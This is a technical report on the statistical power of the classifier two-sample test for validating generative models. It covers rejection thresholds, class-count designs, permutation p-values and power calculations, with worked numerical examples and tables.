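# Statistical power of the classifier two-sample test: test-set size, the accuracy threshold and the detection of a generator's errors

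## How a classifier can test whether generated data match real data

A classifier two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two collections of data come from the same probability distribution. The tester mixes the collections, trains a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to tell which collection each example came from, and checks its accuracy on examples not used in training. If the distributions are identical, a classifier can exceed an accuracy of one half only by luck, so accuracy well above one half is evidence that the distributions differ.

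A common use of the test is to check a generative model, or generator, which is a program that produces new examples resembling real ones, such as images or simulated particle collisions. $P$ denotes the distribution of the real data and $Q$ the distribution of the generator's output. A perfect generator has $Q = P$.

A direct check would compare the two densities, the formulas for how probable each possible example is. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes which of the main types of generator supply one. Normalizing flows turn random noise into data by a reversible transformation and give the density in closed form. Autoregressive models, which build an example one component at a time as large language models do, give it as a product of conditional probabilities. Diffusion models have a density, but computing it exactly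 is impractical, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) provide no exact density. Even when the generator's density is available, the density of the real data is usually unknown. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs of bedrooms, for example. So in most practical settings the tester has only samples from $P$ and samples from $Q$.

Classical two-sample tests, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, work efficiently only when each example is a single number. An image consists of many thousands of numbers, and a classifier can use all of them at once.

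### The procedure

This report concerns the version of the test in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The test starts with equal numbers of real and generated examples.

1. Label every real example 0 and every generated example 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled examples into a random order.
3. Split them into a training set and a test set that share no example.
4. Train a classifier $f$ on the training set. For an example $z$ it returns a score $f(z)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $z$ is generated.
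5. Measure the held-out accuracy. Call each test example generated if its score exceeds 1/2 and real otherwise, and take the share of correct calls.
6. Compare that accuracy with chance, by working out how often one at least as high would turn up if $P = Q$.

In symbols, the held-out accuracy is

$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\Big[\,\mathbb{I}\big(f(z_i) > \tfrac12\big) = l_i\Big],$$

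where $n$ is the test-set size (real and generated examples together), $l_i$ is the label of example $z_i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write $n_{\rm te}$ for this $n$.

Step 3 is essential. When $P = Q$, the labels "real" and "generated" carry no information about the examples, as if they had been assigned at random. In a similar experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, replaced the true categories with random ones, and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on it. One network reached 100% accuracy on its training images by memorizing them, but scored 9.78% on unseen images, where guessing gives 10%. A tester who measured accuracy on the training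 set could therefore get 100% and wrongly conclude that a perfect generator's data differ from real data.

The test should also use real examples that the generator was not trained on, because otherwise a generator that merely copied its training data could pass. Lopez-Paz and Oquab test only with real data withheld from the generator's training, and Diefenbacher and colleagues assume the same.

### A worked example: 116 correct out of 200

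Suppose the test set holds 200 examples, each equally likely to be real or generated, and the classifier labels 116 of them correctly. The test is used to determine whether this held-out accuracy of 58% is significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that $P = Q$. If it holds, each call by the classifier is a fair coin toss, and the number of correct calls behaves like the number of heads in 200 tosses. That number averages 100 but is seldom exactly 100. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is the probability of 116 or more heads:

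$$p = \sum_{k=116}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\,2^{-200} \approx 0.014.$$

The *significance level* $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm that the tester is willing to accept. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when $p < \alpha$. The 116 correct calls lead to rejection at the customary $\alpha = 0.05$ but not at $\alpha = 0.01$, so the tester has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that $\alpha$ is part of a study's design and the p-value is part of its results, though people often confuse the two.

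The test can make two kinds of error. Rejecting the null hypothesis when $P = Q$ is a *type-I error*, and its probability is at most $\alpha$. Failing to reject it when $P \neq Q$ is a *type-II error*, and its probability is $\beta$. The *power* of the test is $1 - \beta$, the probability of detecting a real difference. Unlike $\alpha$, $\beta$ has no single value, because it depends on how large the difference is. For example, a generator that draws faces with three eyes is easier to detect than one that makes the eyes slightly too blue.

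For large $n$ the normal distribution, the bell curve, replaces the long binomial sum. The number of heads in $n$ tosses has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, which for 200 tosses is 7.07. So 116 lies $16/7.07 = 2.26$ standard deviations above the mean. The function $\Phi(x)$ gives the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below $x$. Since $\Phi(2.26) = 0.988$, the approximate p-value is 0.012. (The exact figure is a little higher because heads come in whole numbers; measuring from 115.5 instead of 116 brings the approximation to 0.014.)

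Power calculations also use the inverse of $\Phi$. The *quantile* $z_q$ is the value at which $\Phi(z_q) = q$, so $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ and $z_{0.99} = 2.326$. Some tables don't list $\Phi(x)$ itself. NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, for instance, lists the area between 0 and $x$, so for positive $x$, $\Phi(x)$ is the entry plus 0.5. At $x = 2.26$ the entry is 0.488, which gives $\Phi(2.26) = 0.988$.

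The 116 correct classifications out of 200 are evidence, at the 5% level, that the classifier detected a real difference between the generator's output and the data. The size of that difference is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true accuracy, $0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/200}$, runs from about 51% to 65%, so the classifier might be barely better than guessing or quite good.

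The p-value is calculated by assuming that $P = Q$, so it can't also be the probability that $P = Q$. A p-value of 0.014 therefore doesn't mean that the generator has a 1.4% chance of being perfect. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this mistake among students, researchers and professional statisticians. Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation. A small p-value may mean that the generator is flawed, or that the tester tried ten classifiers and reported the best.

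If the classifier had instead got 104 right, the p-value would be 0.31 and the tester would not reject the null hypothesis. The confidence interval would run from 45% to 59%, so the data would still be compatible with a true accuracy of 59%. Even a true accuracy of exactly 50% would not show that the generated data match the real data, because, as Diefenbacher and colleagues note, accuracy is also near chance when the classifier has failed to learn the relevant differences. High power does not make a failure to reject a measure of how likely this particular generator is to be flawed. Power of 90% means that the test would detect a difference of a stated size in 90% of repetitions, not that a generator which passes has a 10% chance of being flawed.

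### Where the idea came from

The proposal to compare two samples with a classifier goes back to Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, presented at a physics-and-statistics conference in September 2003. Friedman suggested pooling the samples, training a classifier to tell them apart, and using it to score every pooled example. A one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov then compares the scores of the two groups. Because the classifier was trained on the same examples it scores, the published tables for such tests no longer apply. Friedman therefore proposed shuffling the labels many times, retraining and rescoring each time, to estimate the statistic's distribution when the labels carry no information. The tables become valid again if the tester trains and scores on separate data.

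Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, regard Friedman's method as fundamentally different from a test on held-out accuracy. The distinction is reasonable, because Friedman's classifier only reduces many dimensions to one, and an older test then compares the samples on that dimension. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's procedure, the accuracy itself is the test statistic.

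Neuroscientists separately came to use classifier accuracy to compare populations. In *Permutation Tests for Classification*, Golland and Fischl (2003) compared cortical thickness in 50 patients with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 age-matched healthy people. They took better-than-chance classification of new scans as a sign that the two populations differ, and shuffled the labels to test whether chance could explain the accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, the practice has since become increasingly common in neuroscience, perhaps because researchers there are more familiar with classification than with two-sample testing.

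The first version of Kim and colleagues' analysis of power appeared in early 2016. Later that year Lopez-Paz and Oquab proposed the test as a way to judge generators, especially GANs. A GAN already contains a classifier, the discriminator, which learns to spot the generator's fakes while the generator learns to fool it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab advised against reusing the discriminator, since it may have over-fitted to quirks of the generator, and trained a new classifier on new data. In their first attempt on images of bedrooms and faces, the tests reached near-perfect accuracy against every generator, however good its pictures looked, because the fakes had faint checkerboard patterns in their pixels. To get a useful ranking, they had to compare features extracted by a network trained on natural photographs.

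The test is now a routine check in some fields. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) applies it to a generator that models which gravitational-wave signals detectors pick up. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy but does not compute a p-value for it.

### Two different thresholds

Papers on this subject use the word "threshold" for two unrelated numbers.

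The *classification cut-off* is the score above which the classifier labels a single example as generated. Lopez-Paz and Oquab set it at 1/2. Friedman calls the cut-off $t^*$ "a threshold". Diefenbacher and colleagues also use the term "thresholds" when they vary the cut-off from 0 to 1 to see how one kind of mistake increases as the other decreases.

The *rejection threshold* is the accuracy on the whole held-out test set above which the tester declares $P$ and $Q$ different. It depends on $n$ and $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it is about 56% for 200 test examples and about 50.6% for 20,000. The classification cut-off, which determines which examples the classifier labels as generated, stays at 1/2 for both test-set sizes. Changing the rejection threshold can change the test's conclusion but doesn't affect these labels.

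Someone who mistakes chance accuracy, 1/2, for the rejection threshold will reject a perfect generator about 47% of the time with 200 test examples. The notation can also confuse readers, because Lopez-Paz and Oquab write $z_\alpha$ for the rejection threshold, which is an accuracy, while Kim and colleagues use the same symbol for a quantile of the normal distribution.

### What fixes the power

How likely the test is to detect a flawed generator depends on the test-set size $n$, the significance level $\alpha$, the accuracy excess $\varepsilon$, and the variance of the statistic.

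Golland and Fischl trained a classifier on 40 brain scans and tested it on 10, 20 or 40 others. Its accuracy was 70 or 71% each time, but the p-value fell from 0.17 to 0.05 to 0.007 as $n$ grew. Tossing a fair coin gives almost the same figures. The chance of at least 7 heads in 10 tosses is 0.17, of at least 14 in 20 is 0.058, and of at least 28 in 40 is 0.008. Chance fluctuations in accuracy shrink with the square root of $n$, so four times as many test examples halve them.

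Lowering the significance level $\alpha$ reduces false alarms, but it also raises the rejection threshold, so the test misses more real differences and has less power.

The accuracy excess $\varepsilon$ is the trained classifier's true accuracy (its expected accuracy on new examples) minus one half. In the example of 116 correct out of 200, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, but the true value is unknown. The excess depends on both the generator and the classifier. A bad generator tested with a weak classifier can give the same small $\varepsilon$ as a good generator tested with a strong one, and the test has the same power in both cases.

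The variance measures how much the statistic scatters from one test set to the next. If the examples are independent, each classification contributes a variance of $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)(\tfrac12-\varepsilon) = \tfrac14 - \varepsilon^2$, and averaging over the test set divides this by $n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.08$ the contribution is 0.2436, only slightly below the 0.25 of a fair coin. When accuracy is the statistic, the tester therefore cannot control the variance separately from $\varepsilon$ and $n$. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a right-or-wrong count can be noisy, and that the same argument extends to statistics that use the classifier's scores directly.

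## Setting the accuracy threshold for rejection

The example of 116 correct calls out of 200 compared a classifier with a fair coin. The same comparison gives a rejection threshold for any test-set size, once the tester knows the *null distribution*, which is how held-out accuracy varies across test sets when the generator is perfect. This distribution depends on how the tester assembled the test set.

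### Labels decided by coin flip

Suppose the tester flips a coin for each test example, to decide whether to take it from the real data or from the generator. If $P = Q$, the example carries no clue about how the coin fell, so whatever the classifier calls it, the call is right with probability 1/2. That holds for an excellent classifier, for a useless one, and for one that calls everything generated. The number of correct calls $X$ therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses. Dividing that count by $n$ gives an accuracy with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$, and so a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. By the normal approximation, the accuracy that a perfect generator exceeds with probability $\alpha$ is

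$$c = \frac12 + \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

The formula does not depend on the classifier or the kind of data. Retraining the classifier would normally add some scatter by changing its true accuracy, but when $P = Q$ every classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 1/2, so retraining adds none.

An exact test does not use the normal approximation and sets the threshold at the smallest count $k$ with $\Pr(X \ge k) \le \alpha$. The table compares the two thresholds at $\alpha = 0.05$. The percentage in brackets is the true false-alarm rate, calculated from the binomial distribution.

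| Test-set size $n$ | Threshold $c$ | Normal formula rejects from | Exact test rejects from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.684 | 14 correct (5.8%) | 15 correct (2.1%) |
| 100 | 0.582 | 59 correct (4.4%) | 59 correct (4.4%) |
| 200 | 0.558 | 112 correct (5.2%) | 113 correct (3.8%) |
| 1,000 | 0.526 | 527 correct (4.7%) | 527 correct (4.7%) |
| 10,000 | 0.508 | 5,083 correct (4.9%) | 5,083 correct (4.9%) |

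At $n = 200$ the two methods give different decisions only for 112 correct answers. The normal formula rejects at that count, which puts its false-rejection rate slightly above the permitted 5%. From about 1,000 test examples, the choice of method hardly matters. Tightening the significance level from $\alpha = 0.05$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ has a larger effect, raising the threshold for 1,000 examples from 0.526 to 0.537.

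Some testers report a lower confidence bound on the accuracy instead of a threshold. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to check whether two sets of self-driving-car recordings come from the same mix of traffic situations. It reports the Wilson lower bound, the lowest true accuracy compatible with the observed one at the chosen confidence level. This bound is above 1/2 exactly when the observed accuracy exceeds $c$, so both approaches reject in the same cases.

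The bound also lets a tester require accuracy to exceed chance by a set margin. Lu and colleagues look further into a difference only if the bound is at least 0.51. They justify that figure on the grounds that, with about 20,000 test examples, a 95% confidence interval around chance has a half-width of roughly 0.005, which puts an accuracy of 0.51 just outside the interval. The half-width is actually $1.96/(2\sqrt{20{,}000}) = 0.0069$, though 0.51 is still outside the interval. But their rule applies to the lower bound, and for a 95% lower bound to reach 0.51, the observed accuracy has to be about 0.516.

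### What the coarse steps cost

With 20 test examples, accuracy can only change in steps of five percentage points. Rejecting at 14 or more correct calls would give a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, above the 5% limit, so the exact test requires at least 15. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.1%, but the test then misses more real differences. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least 15 of 20 right with probability 0.42.

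The tester can use the unused part of the 5% false-alarm allowance by randomizing: always reject at 15 or more, and reject with probability $(0.05 - 0.0207)/0.0370 = 0.79$ at exactly 14. This makes the false-alarm rate exactly 5% and raises the power against a true accuracy of 70% from 42% to 57%. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, describe a randomized rule of this kind and point out that the verdict may depend on a random decision, which makes the test less reproducible.

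Because the threshold must be a whole number of correct answers, a larger test set can have less power than a smaller one. With 18 examples, the exact test rejects from 13 correct, at a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Its power against a true accuracy of 70% is 53%, compared with 42% for 20 examples. Power rises with $n$ in a saw-toothed line, so a tester limited to a few dozen examples should compute the exact false-alarm rate for several nearby values of $n$ before choosing one.

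Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, attribute much of accuracy's weakness as a test statistic to its discreteness. In simulations with 40 examples of 23 numbers each, they compared the accuracy of a linear classifier, measured on its own training examples, with Hotelling's $T^2$, a classical statistic for a difference in means. For differences of intermediate size, $T^2$ had roughly twice the power. But accuracy also ignores how far each example lies from the classifier's boundary, and that loss of information persists in large samples. The steps alone therefore probably reduce power by less than this comparison suggests. Rosenblatt and colleagues also note that larger test sets reduce the effect of discreteness, and in the table above the exact test at 1,000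 examples already has a false-positive rate of 4.7%, close to the 5% allowed.

### Fixed class counts

Many testers use a fixed number of examples from each class, say 500 real and 500 generated, instead of choosing each label by coin flip. This changes the null distribution of the accuracy. For example, a classifier that calls everything generated has an accuracy of exactly 50% on every test set with fixed, equal class counts, but with coin-flip labels its accuracy equals the share of generated examples, which varies from test set to test set.

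More generally, suppose the classifier calls a share $r$ of examples generated. If $P = Q$, it does so at the same rate in both classes. It is then right on each generated example with probability $r$ and on each real one with probability $1 - r$. Either way the variance of a single call is $r(1-r)$. With $n/2$ examples in each class, the accuracy has mean 1/2 and variance

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}.$$

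Coin-flip labels add the variation in the class counts themselves, which contributes $(1-2r)^2/(4n)$. The two parts sum to $1/(4n)$, the binomial variance from before. At $r = 1/2$ the extra part is zero and the binomial threshold is right for fixed counts too. As $r$ moves away from one half, the binomial threshold becomes too strict. The correct one is

$$c_r = \frac12 + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

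For $r = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives a threshold of 0.516 rather than 0.526. A tester who keeps 0.526 has a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% instead of 5%, but misses more real differences.

Shares like this arise naturally. If a face generator's only visible flaw is an occasional third eye, a good classifier labels only those faces as generated and all others as real. If the generator never produces some rare kind of image, the classifier can be sure only about that kind, and $r$ is close to 1. A later section works out how many fewer test examples are needed in this case with the right variance.

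A badly placed boundary has a similar effect. In *Conformal C2ST*, Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025) moved a classifier's boundary away from its best position, halfway between the centres of two bell-shaped distributions in the plane that lie 0.5 apart. The power of the accuracy test fell rapidly. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a misplaced boundary lowers the true accuracy, but the rest depends on the threshold. If the boundary moves by 1.5 towards the generated distribution's centre and past it, true accuracy falls from 59.9% to 53.3%, and the classifier calls only 7% of examples generated. With 500 test examples from each distribution, the test then detects the difference about 80% of the time using the binomial threshold of 52.6%, and about 99% of the time using the threshold for fixed class counts, which is 51.4%.

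A tester whose labels came from coin flips can also use the smaller variance. The numbers of real and generated examples in the test set carry no information about whether $P = Q$, so the tester can treat them as fixed once they are known. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) does this and argues that the resulting test has at least as much power as one based on overall accuracy with the binomial variance.

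The procedure of Lopez-Paz and Oquab falls between the two designs. They pool equal numbers of real and generated examples and shuffle them before splitting, so the class counts in the training set determine those in the test set. If the training set happens to hold slightly more generated examples, the test set holds slightly fewer. A classifier that has learned to favour the more common class in training then favours the less common one in the test set. Its expected test accuracy is therefore slightly below 1/2 even when the generator is perfect, which makes false alarms rarer.

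Their experiments fit that pattern. They ran two experiments at $\alpha = 0.01$ using the normal approximation, one with research articles and one with photographs of faces. In each, they ran a neural-network classifier 500 times on pairs of samples from the same source. Both false-alarm rates were 0.002, or one rejection where five would be expected. If the true rate were 1%, each experiment would have about a 4% chance of producing at most one rejection. The test was probably stricter than its stated level, and the leftover class counts are one possible reason.

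### Unequal numbers of real and generated examples

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. With 900 real and 100 generated test examples, a classifier that labels every example real scores 90%, and a tester who compares this with 1/2 would almost certainly reject a perfect generator.

The remedy is to compute the accuracy separately for the real examples, $\hat t_0$, and the generated ones, $\hat t_1$, and average the two to get the *balanced accuracy*. A classifier that calls everything real gets 100% of one class right and 0% of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. When $P = Q$, the per-class accuracies have expected values $1 - r$ and $r$, which sum to 1. Chance performance is therefore 1/2 at any ratio of class sizes, as Kim and colleagues note.

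Balanced accuracy doesn't make up for the scarcity of the smaller class. With $n_0$ real and $n_1$ generated test examples its null variance is

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right),$$

and for 900 and 100 examples this equals the variance from a balanced test set of only 360. Since a generator can usually produce as many examples as the tester wants, it is normally cheap to avoid the imbalance.

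The classification cut-off also matters. Hediger and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest possible overall error, which uses a cut-off of 1/2, can't support a reliable test when the classes are unequal. Suppose 90% of the examples are real. This classifier labels an example as generated only if it is more than nine times as likely under the generator as under the real data. A generator may have many errors but none that large. The classifier then labels everything as real, its balanced accuracy is exactly 1/2, and adding test examples won't reveal the errors. Setting the cut-off to the share of generated examples in the training set, here 0.1, solves this, because the ideal classifier then has a balanced accuracy above 1/2 whenever $P \neq Q$.

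Since $r$ is unknown, the tester has to estimate the variance from the test set. Kim and colleagues use a *studentized* statistic, which means that they divide the deviation from chance by a standard error computed from the same data. In terms of accuracies, their test rejects when

$$\frac{\hat t_0 + \hat t_1 - 1}{\sqrt{\hat t_0(1-\hat t_0)/n_0 + \hat t_1(1-\hat t_1)/n_1}} > z_{1-\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier calls 60 of 500 generated examples generated, and 40 of 500 real ones. It is right on 520 of 1,000, an accuracy of 52%. The binomial threshold is 52.6%, and the exact binomial p-value is 0.11. The studentized statistic is

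$$\frac{0.92 + 0.12 - 1}{\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/500 + 0.12\times0.88/500}} = 2.11,$$

with a p-value of 0.017. The binomial calculation sees 20 correct calls more than expected out of 1,000. The studentized test effectively compares 60 with 40, which is better evidence of a difference.

Kim and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of this test is at most $\alpha$ in the limit of large samples. They also prove that the test is *consistent*, meaning that if the classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount, the power approaches 1 as the samples grow. The proof assumes that both per-class accuracies converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. There is no guarantee for small samples, and the approximation is worst when the classifier labels only a few examples as generated. If it labels none as generated, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the tester should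 not reject.

### Shuffling the labels

Friedman, and later Golland and Fischl, shuffled the labels, which avoids the normal approximation. The tester rejects if the observed accuracy ranks high enough among the accuracies from the shuffled labels. Kim and colleagues describe two ways to do the shuffling.

In *half-permutation*, the tester trains the classifier once and shuffles only the test labels, so each shuffle requires only a recount of the correct predictions. In *full permutation*, the tester pools the training and test sets, shuffles all the labels, and trains a new classifier for every shuffle. Both methods keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ at every sample size, and Kim and colleagues prove both consistent under the same conditions as the studentized test. Full permutation can be far slower, since 999 retrainings take about a week if each takes ten minutes.

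Kim and colleagues suggest that full permutation may be more powerful, since half-permutation produces fewer distinct accuracies. Half-permutation keeps the classifier's calls fixed, so swapping the labels of a real and a generated example changes the number of correct calls by two or not at all. In the example with 100 of 1,000 examples called generated, the number correct is always even. Half-permutation rejects when at least 518 calls are correct, and its false-alarm rate is a little under 4%.

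That is still far below the binomial threshold of 527, because half-permutation keeps the classifier's calls and so uses the right value of $r$. Full permutation trains new classifiers on meaningless labels. These will often call about half the examples generated, whatever the original classifier did, so the threshold built from them will be close to 527. When the original classifier has $r$ far from one half, half-permutation can therefore be more powerful as well as faster. It doesn't need a random number generator, because the distribution over all possible shuffles has a known formula, the hypergeometric distribution. The test is then the same as Fisher's exact test on the table of labels and calls. For the 520 correct calls it gives a p-value of about 0.02.

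If the tester does shuffle at random, the observed labelling has to count as one of the shuffles. With $B$ random shuffles the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as observed}}{B + 1}.$$

Leaving out the added 1s allows a p-value of zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) rules out, and raises the false-alarm rate. With 20 shuffles, a tester who rejects when at most 5% of them match or beat the observed accuracy still rejects if one shuffle does, so the false-alarm rate (ignoring ties) is $2/21$, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, so the mistake matters mainly when there are few shuffles or the significance level is very small.

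Hemerik and Goeman prove that including the observed labelling keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for any number of random shuffles. Their proof requires the shuffles to come from a *group*, a set in which doing one shuffle after another always gives a shuffle in the set. All possible shuffles form a group, but "balanced" shuffles, in which each new class takes half its members from each old class, do not, and they lead to too many false alarms.

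At $\alpha = 0.05$ the test needs at least 19 shuffles to be able to reject, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. Kim and colleagues' proof of consistency requires more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ shuffles, which they illustrate with 20 or more at this level. But 20 shuffles are slightly worse than 19. In both cases the test rejects only if the observed accuracy exceeds the accuracy from every shuffle, and with 20 there is one more to exceed. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that power keeps rising and falling in this way however many shuffles are added, and that at the usual significance levels it peaks where $(B+1)\alpha$ is a whole number. So 99 shuffles are better than 100, and 999 are better than 1,000. The gain is small. By their bound, at $\alpha = 0.05$ going from 19 shuffles to 20 lowers power by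 at most 2 percentage points, and going from 999 to 1,000 lowers it by at most 0.3.

The better reason to use many shuffles is that a p-value from only a few is imprecise and can't get very small. In one experiment with artificial data, Lu and colleagues report the same p-value, 0.012, for held-out accuracies of 53.1% and 64.9%. They used between 60 and 80 shuffles, and $1/81$ is 0.012, so both p-values were the smallest that 80 shuffles can give. With the thousands of test examples they used, even 53.1% is at least six standard deviations above chance. A tester who runs many tests needs much smaller p-values, and therefore many more shuffles. For cases where each shuffle requires retraining a classifier, Cha and colleagues point to sequential methods, which stop shuffling early if the answer is already clear and still control the false-alarm rate.

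## Calculating power and the test-set size it requires

The rejection threshold depends only on how held-out accuracy varies when the generator is perfect. Power also depends on the *alternative distribution*, which is the distribution of held-out accuracy when the generator is flawed and the classifier has learned something about the flaw, so that its true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$.

### How accuracy varies when the generator is flawed

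After training, the classifier no longer changes. With coin-flip labels, it is right about each randomly drawn test example with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The number of correct calls is therefore binomial, like the number of heads from a biased coin. Each call has the variance $\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2$ given earlier, so the accuracy has

$$\text{mean } \tfrac12+\varepsilon \quad\text{and variance}\quad \frac{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}{n},$$

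and for large $n$ it is approximately normal. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, and Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, both derive this for the test errors of any fixed classifier. Langford adds that the result rests on one assumption that nobody can verify, namely that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

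Lopez-Paz and Oquab use the same mean and variance but present them as an approximation. They give each test example its own probability $p_i$ of being classified correctly, since some examples are easier than others. The number of correct classifications then follows a *Poisson binomial* distribution, like the number of heads from $n$ coins with different biases. They replace it with a binomial that uses the average probability $\bar p$. The binomial's variance, $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$, is exact when the test examples are drawn at random. For a fixed set of examples, it is too large by $\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$, according to *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019).

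For example, suppose one generated face in five has a third eye, and the classifier calls those faces generated and all others real. Three-eyed faces make up 10% of the test set, and the classifier is always right about them. Of the remaining 90%, five in nine are real, so it is right about each with probability 5/9. Its true accuracy is $0.1 + 0.9\times\tfrac59 = 0.6$. If the share of three-eyed faces is fixed at 10%, the variance per call averages $0.9\times\tfrac59\times\tfrac49 = 0.222$. But their number varies between test sets, which adds $0.1\times(1-0.6)^2+0.9\times(\tfrac59-0.6)^2 = 0.018$. The total is the binomial variance, $0.6\times0.4 = 0.24$. The two parts add up to the binomial variance for any mixture of easy and hard examples.

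The cancellation is incomplete when the class counts are fixed, because the numbers of real and generated examples no longer vary. Hediger and colleagues show that, for a given classifier and given class counts, the number of errors within each class is binomial. The three-eye classifier is right about every real face and 20% of generated ones, so its variance per call is $(0+0.16)/2=0.08$ instead of 0.24. With 154 test faces and the ordinary binomial threshold, this raises the power from about 80% to more than 90%. But a smaller variance lowers the power if the true accuracy is below the threshold, because the test then rejects only when chance lifts the observed accuracy high enough. The formulas below assume coin-flip labels.

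The power calculations also assume a single trained classifier, but retraining on other data would change $\varepsilon$. Lu and colleagues therefore split the variance of the accuracy into the variance from the finite test set, which is at most $1/(4n)$, and the variance of the true accuracy across trainings. Adding test examples reduces only the first. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ averages 0.04 across trainings with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 test examples, the average power is about 77%, compared with 81% if every training gave exactly 0.04.

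### From the threshold to the power

The test misses a real difference when the held-out accuracy $\hat t$ does not exceed the threshold $c = \tfrac12 + z_{1-\alpha}/(2\sqrt n)$. The probability of that is the type-II error:

$$\beta = \Pr\left(\hat t \le \frac12+\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{2\sqrt n}\right).$$

Subtracting the mean of the alternative distribution from both sides gives

$$\beta = \Pr\left(\hat t - \frac12 - \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{2\sqrt n}-\varepsilon\right).$$

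The left side is now approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}\,/\sqrt n$. Dividing by that standard deviation turns the probability into a value of $\Phi$:

$$\beta = \Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}/(2\sqrt n)-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}\,/\sqrt n}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}/2-\varepsilon\sqrt n}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

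Since $1-\Phi(x)=\Phi(-x)$, the power is

$$1-\beta = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n-z_{1-\alpha}/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

which is Theorem 1 of Lopez-Paz and Oquab.

For a classifier with a true accuracy of 54% and a test set of 1,000 examples, the threshold at $\alpha=0.05$ is 52.6%. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.2484/1000}=0.0158$, so the threshold lies 0.89 standard deviations below the true accuracy. The test misses the difference with probability $\Phi(-0.89)=0.19$ and detects it with probability 0.81.

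The same calculation for other cases, again at $\alpha=0.05$, gives this table.

| True accuracy | $\varepsilon$ | Power, $n=200$ | Power, $n=1{,}000$ | Power, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| 52% | 0.02 | 14% | 35% | 99% |
| 53% | 0.03 | 21% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 54% | 0.04 | 30% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 41% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

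With 1,000 test examples, a classifier that is right 52% of the time goes undetected about two times in three. When the test does reject, the measured accuracy is too high. Rejection requires at least 527 correct calls, so the measured accuracy is at least 2.7 percentage points above chance, when the true figure is 2. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe this exaggeration as a general hazard of experiments with low power.

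When the true accuracy equals the threshold, the power is exactly 50%, because the numerator in the power formula is zero and $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$. The measured accuracy falls below its mean half the time, so a tester who wants to detect a given true accuracy reliably has to set the threshold well below that accuracy.

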